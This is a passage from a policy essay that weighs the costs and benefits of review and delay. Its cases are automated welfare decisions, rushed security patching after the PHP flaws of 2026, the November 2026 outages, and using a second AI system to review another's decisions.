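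Large projects also have organized opponents who read drafts for mistakes and go to court. In Bennon and Wilson's study, they sued over 28% of the energy and transport projects. But a claimant may never learn why a system refused her, or even that it did. In Michigan, about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed turned out to be wrong. With fewer outsiders to catch errors, an office that decides claims has more reason to look for them itself. Claimants are also less likely to use its checks to block sound decisions, because they rarely have the money or the motive to hold one up for years.

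Finally, agencies usually study each project separately, so an error in one power line's floodplain map does not affect the next project. An AI system can repeat one mistake in every similar case, as Robodebt's much simpler software did. Testing the system before launch is therefore more valuable, and approving its decisions case by case is more wasteful, because reviewers would correct the same error again and again.

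### The arguments for speed

Most arguments for speed are about one or two terms in the rule. The table lists what would have to be true for each argument to justify skipping a check.

| Argument | Main term | When it defeats the check |
|---|---|---|
| There are too many decisions to review | d | Overworked reviewers catch too few mistakes |
| The system is more accurate than people | p and f | Mistakes are rare or cheap, or reviewers often overturn correct decisions |
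| Rivals will not wait | k | A day's lead is worth more than the failures that a day of testing would prevent |
| Waiting has victims | k·t | The check itself causes the wait |
| Opponents misuse the procedure | f and B | They often stop or delay sound decisions |

A large number of decisions is not by itself a reason to drop a check. If reviewing one claim is worth $6, reviewing 10,000 is worth $60,000, and the office can afford the staff to do it. Volume becomes a good reason when the office does not hire enough reviewers and each one has to hurry.

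Greater accuracy is a better argument for skipping review. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits check stops being worthwhile once the system's error rate falls below about 1.6%. But at an error rate of 0.1%, review would still be worthwhile for any decision where a mistake could cost more than about $80,000. A very accurate system may therefore need no review for most claims and careful review for a few.

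The strength of the argument about rivals depends on how often the delay occurs. The argument is weaker against a month of testing before a military adopts a system, which delays it only once, than against required approval of each use, which adds a delay every time.

With automatic emergency braking, delay is so harmful that almost no realistic rate of catching errors would justify waiting for the driver's permission. Engineers can still test the brakes for months before the car goes on sale, because that testing adds no delay on the road.

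The rule leaves out the projects, good or bad, that companies never propose because they fear a long review. Anyone who uses it to judge a whole permitting system, instead of one decision, has to estimate the effect of those missing projects separately.

### Patching before attackers arrive

Repairing software flaws is a hard case because both haste and delay can cause serious harm. A software maker publishes a fix, called a patch, and each user decides when to install it. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official and chief information officer of Chicago, used to let patches "bake in" while other organizations found out whether they broke anything. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) argues that waiting is now too risky for companies.

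One reason is the number of patches. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 170 flaws in October 2025 and about 1,400 a year later. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, had told organizations to prepare for this because AI lets skilled people exploit old weaknesses quickly and on a large scale.

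Attackers can also move fast. On October 21, 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, released a patch for flaws that AI had helped to find. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged organizations to patch immediately or take the system offline until they could.

Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reports that experts played down the risk of mass attacks using the PHP flaws for several days because nobody had shown a working method. Two security companies announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. By Sunday, October 25, several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws. The next evening, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added them to its list of flaws under attack and gave civilian agencies until Thursday to patch.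 Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, notes that the security community had come under scrutiny because earlier warnings were slow to come true.

In a case like this, k can rise a hundredfold in a week. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of breaking a company's website, which would cost $100,000. A two-day test costs $300 and would catch 70% of such failures, so it prevents $1,400 in losses on average. A break-in would cost $1 million.

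| | Before anyone has a working attack | Once attacks begin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in each day | 0.01% | 1% |
| Cost of two days' delay | $200 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the test and the delay | $500 | $20,300 |
| Average loss that the test prevents | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Is the test worthwhile? | Yes | No |

For the PHP flaws, a two-day test that began on October 21 would have ended before experts found working attacks. But nobody could have known that in advance, and an AI system might have found one the first night. Going offline replaces an unknown risk with a loss the company can estimate.

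Speed also led to a poor fix. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers patched seven critical flaws in November, including one left by an incomplete fix in October. The October patch was probably still better than none, but organizations that hurried to install it had to patch again.

### The outages of November 2026

Within weeks of the PHP alert, a series of breakdowns seemed to show the harm hurrying can do. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected the explanations for them.

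| Date | Organization | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | A failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance," according to the agency |

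The government and the companies said they had no evidence of an attack. Officials also told a House committee that the disruptions came from routine maintenance and patching (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*).

The evidence that fixes for AI-found flaws caused an outage is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did not "come back up" as expected after patching that followed the PHP alert. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that multiple sources gave the same explanation. Stanciuc relays a broader claim from three unnamed people that bank executives and the NSA had blamed that week's outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws. Her outlet did not verify the claim, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its own outage.

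Even the NSA case does not show that the agency patched too quickly. The outage came almost four weeks after the first PHP patch, so the staff may have had time for testing. The network carried classified messages and appeared to be working again by November 20 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). Three days without it could be acceptable if that kept intruders out. The agency itself had advised in October going offline rather than staying unpatched. But that advice was mainly about internet-connected systems, and an internal network might have been much harder for an attacker to reach. If so, the NSA could have taken longer to test the patch.

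Microsoft's outage shows the risk of relying on time alone. The defective fix had been in use for months before the failure, so waiting a few more days would probably not have revealed the problem, but a test that imitated a server upgrade might have.

In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal civilian agencies to patch dangerous flaws quickly and put off the less dangerous ones. Agencies consider whether the system is open to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. These factors amount to an estimate of k. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that a flaw with the worst rating on all four must be fixed within three days, and that agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt the schedule. The firm describes the deadlines as "bordering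 on unrealistic" and warns that agencies may lack the information to rate a flaw.

CISA shortens the wait before patching to three days, but agencies that meet this deadline must also check afterward whether an attacker got in before the patch. An organization could reduce the remaining risk by patching a few machines first and keeping a quick way to reverse the change. Goldstein still wants a person who understands the system to approve what goes into use, and he wants companies to spend as much on stability as on new technology. Having more staff to test patches would lower t without reducing scrutiny.

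### AI as the second reviewer

An AI reviewer could greatly reduce the cost of both review and delay. Suppose the benefits office replaces its caseworkers' checks with a second AI system that costs $0.10 per claim and answers immediately. If this system wrongly stops 1% of sound decisions, its total cost is about $2 per claim, nearly all of it from false stops. It would need to catch only about 2% of the first system's mistakes to be worthwhile, compared with 24% for the caseworkers.

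Even that low catch rate is not guaranteed, because the two systems may make the same mistakes. If both get the same 2% of claims wrong, the reviewer is 98% accurate but catches none of the first system's mistakes. The office therefore cannot work out d from a supplier's figure for overall accuracy. It has to find mistakes that its first system made and see how many the second one catches.

Two copies of the same model are the most likely to fail together. A model from another company may help, but not enough if both systems work from the same incomplete information. A second system that saw only the yearly pay figures used in Robodebt could have approved the same false debts. Suppose half of the first system's mistakes come from records that neither system has, and the reviewer catches 90% of the rest. The reviewer then catches 45% of all the mistakes.

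People can also miss the same errors as a machine. Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that its automated check missed, so replacing an AI reviewer with a person does not guarantee an independent check. The office should measure human and AI reviewers in the same way.

It could also use them together, with the second system checking every claim and a person reviewing only the disagreements. With an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 45%, the second system would flag 90 of the 200 wrong decisions in a day's 10,000 claims, along with 98 correct ones. Two caseworkers could examine all 188 at five minutes each. If they recognized 80% of the 90 wrong decisions, they would correct 72, more than the 60 that 104 caseworkers would catch at the original rate of 30%. They might well reach 80%, because almost half the decisions they saw would be wrong, and people who often find mistakes have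 more reason to keep looking.
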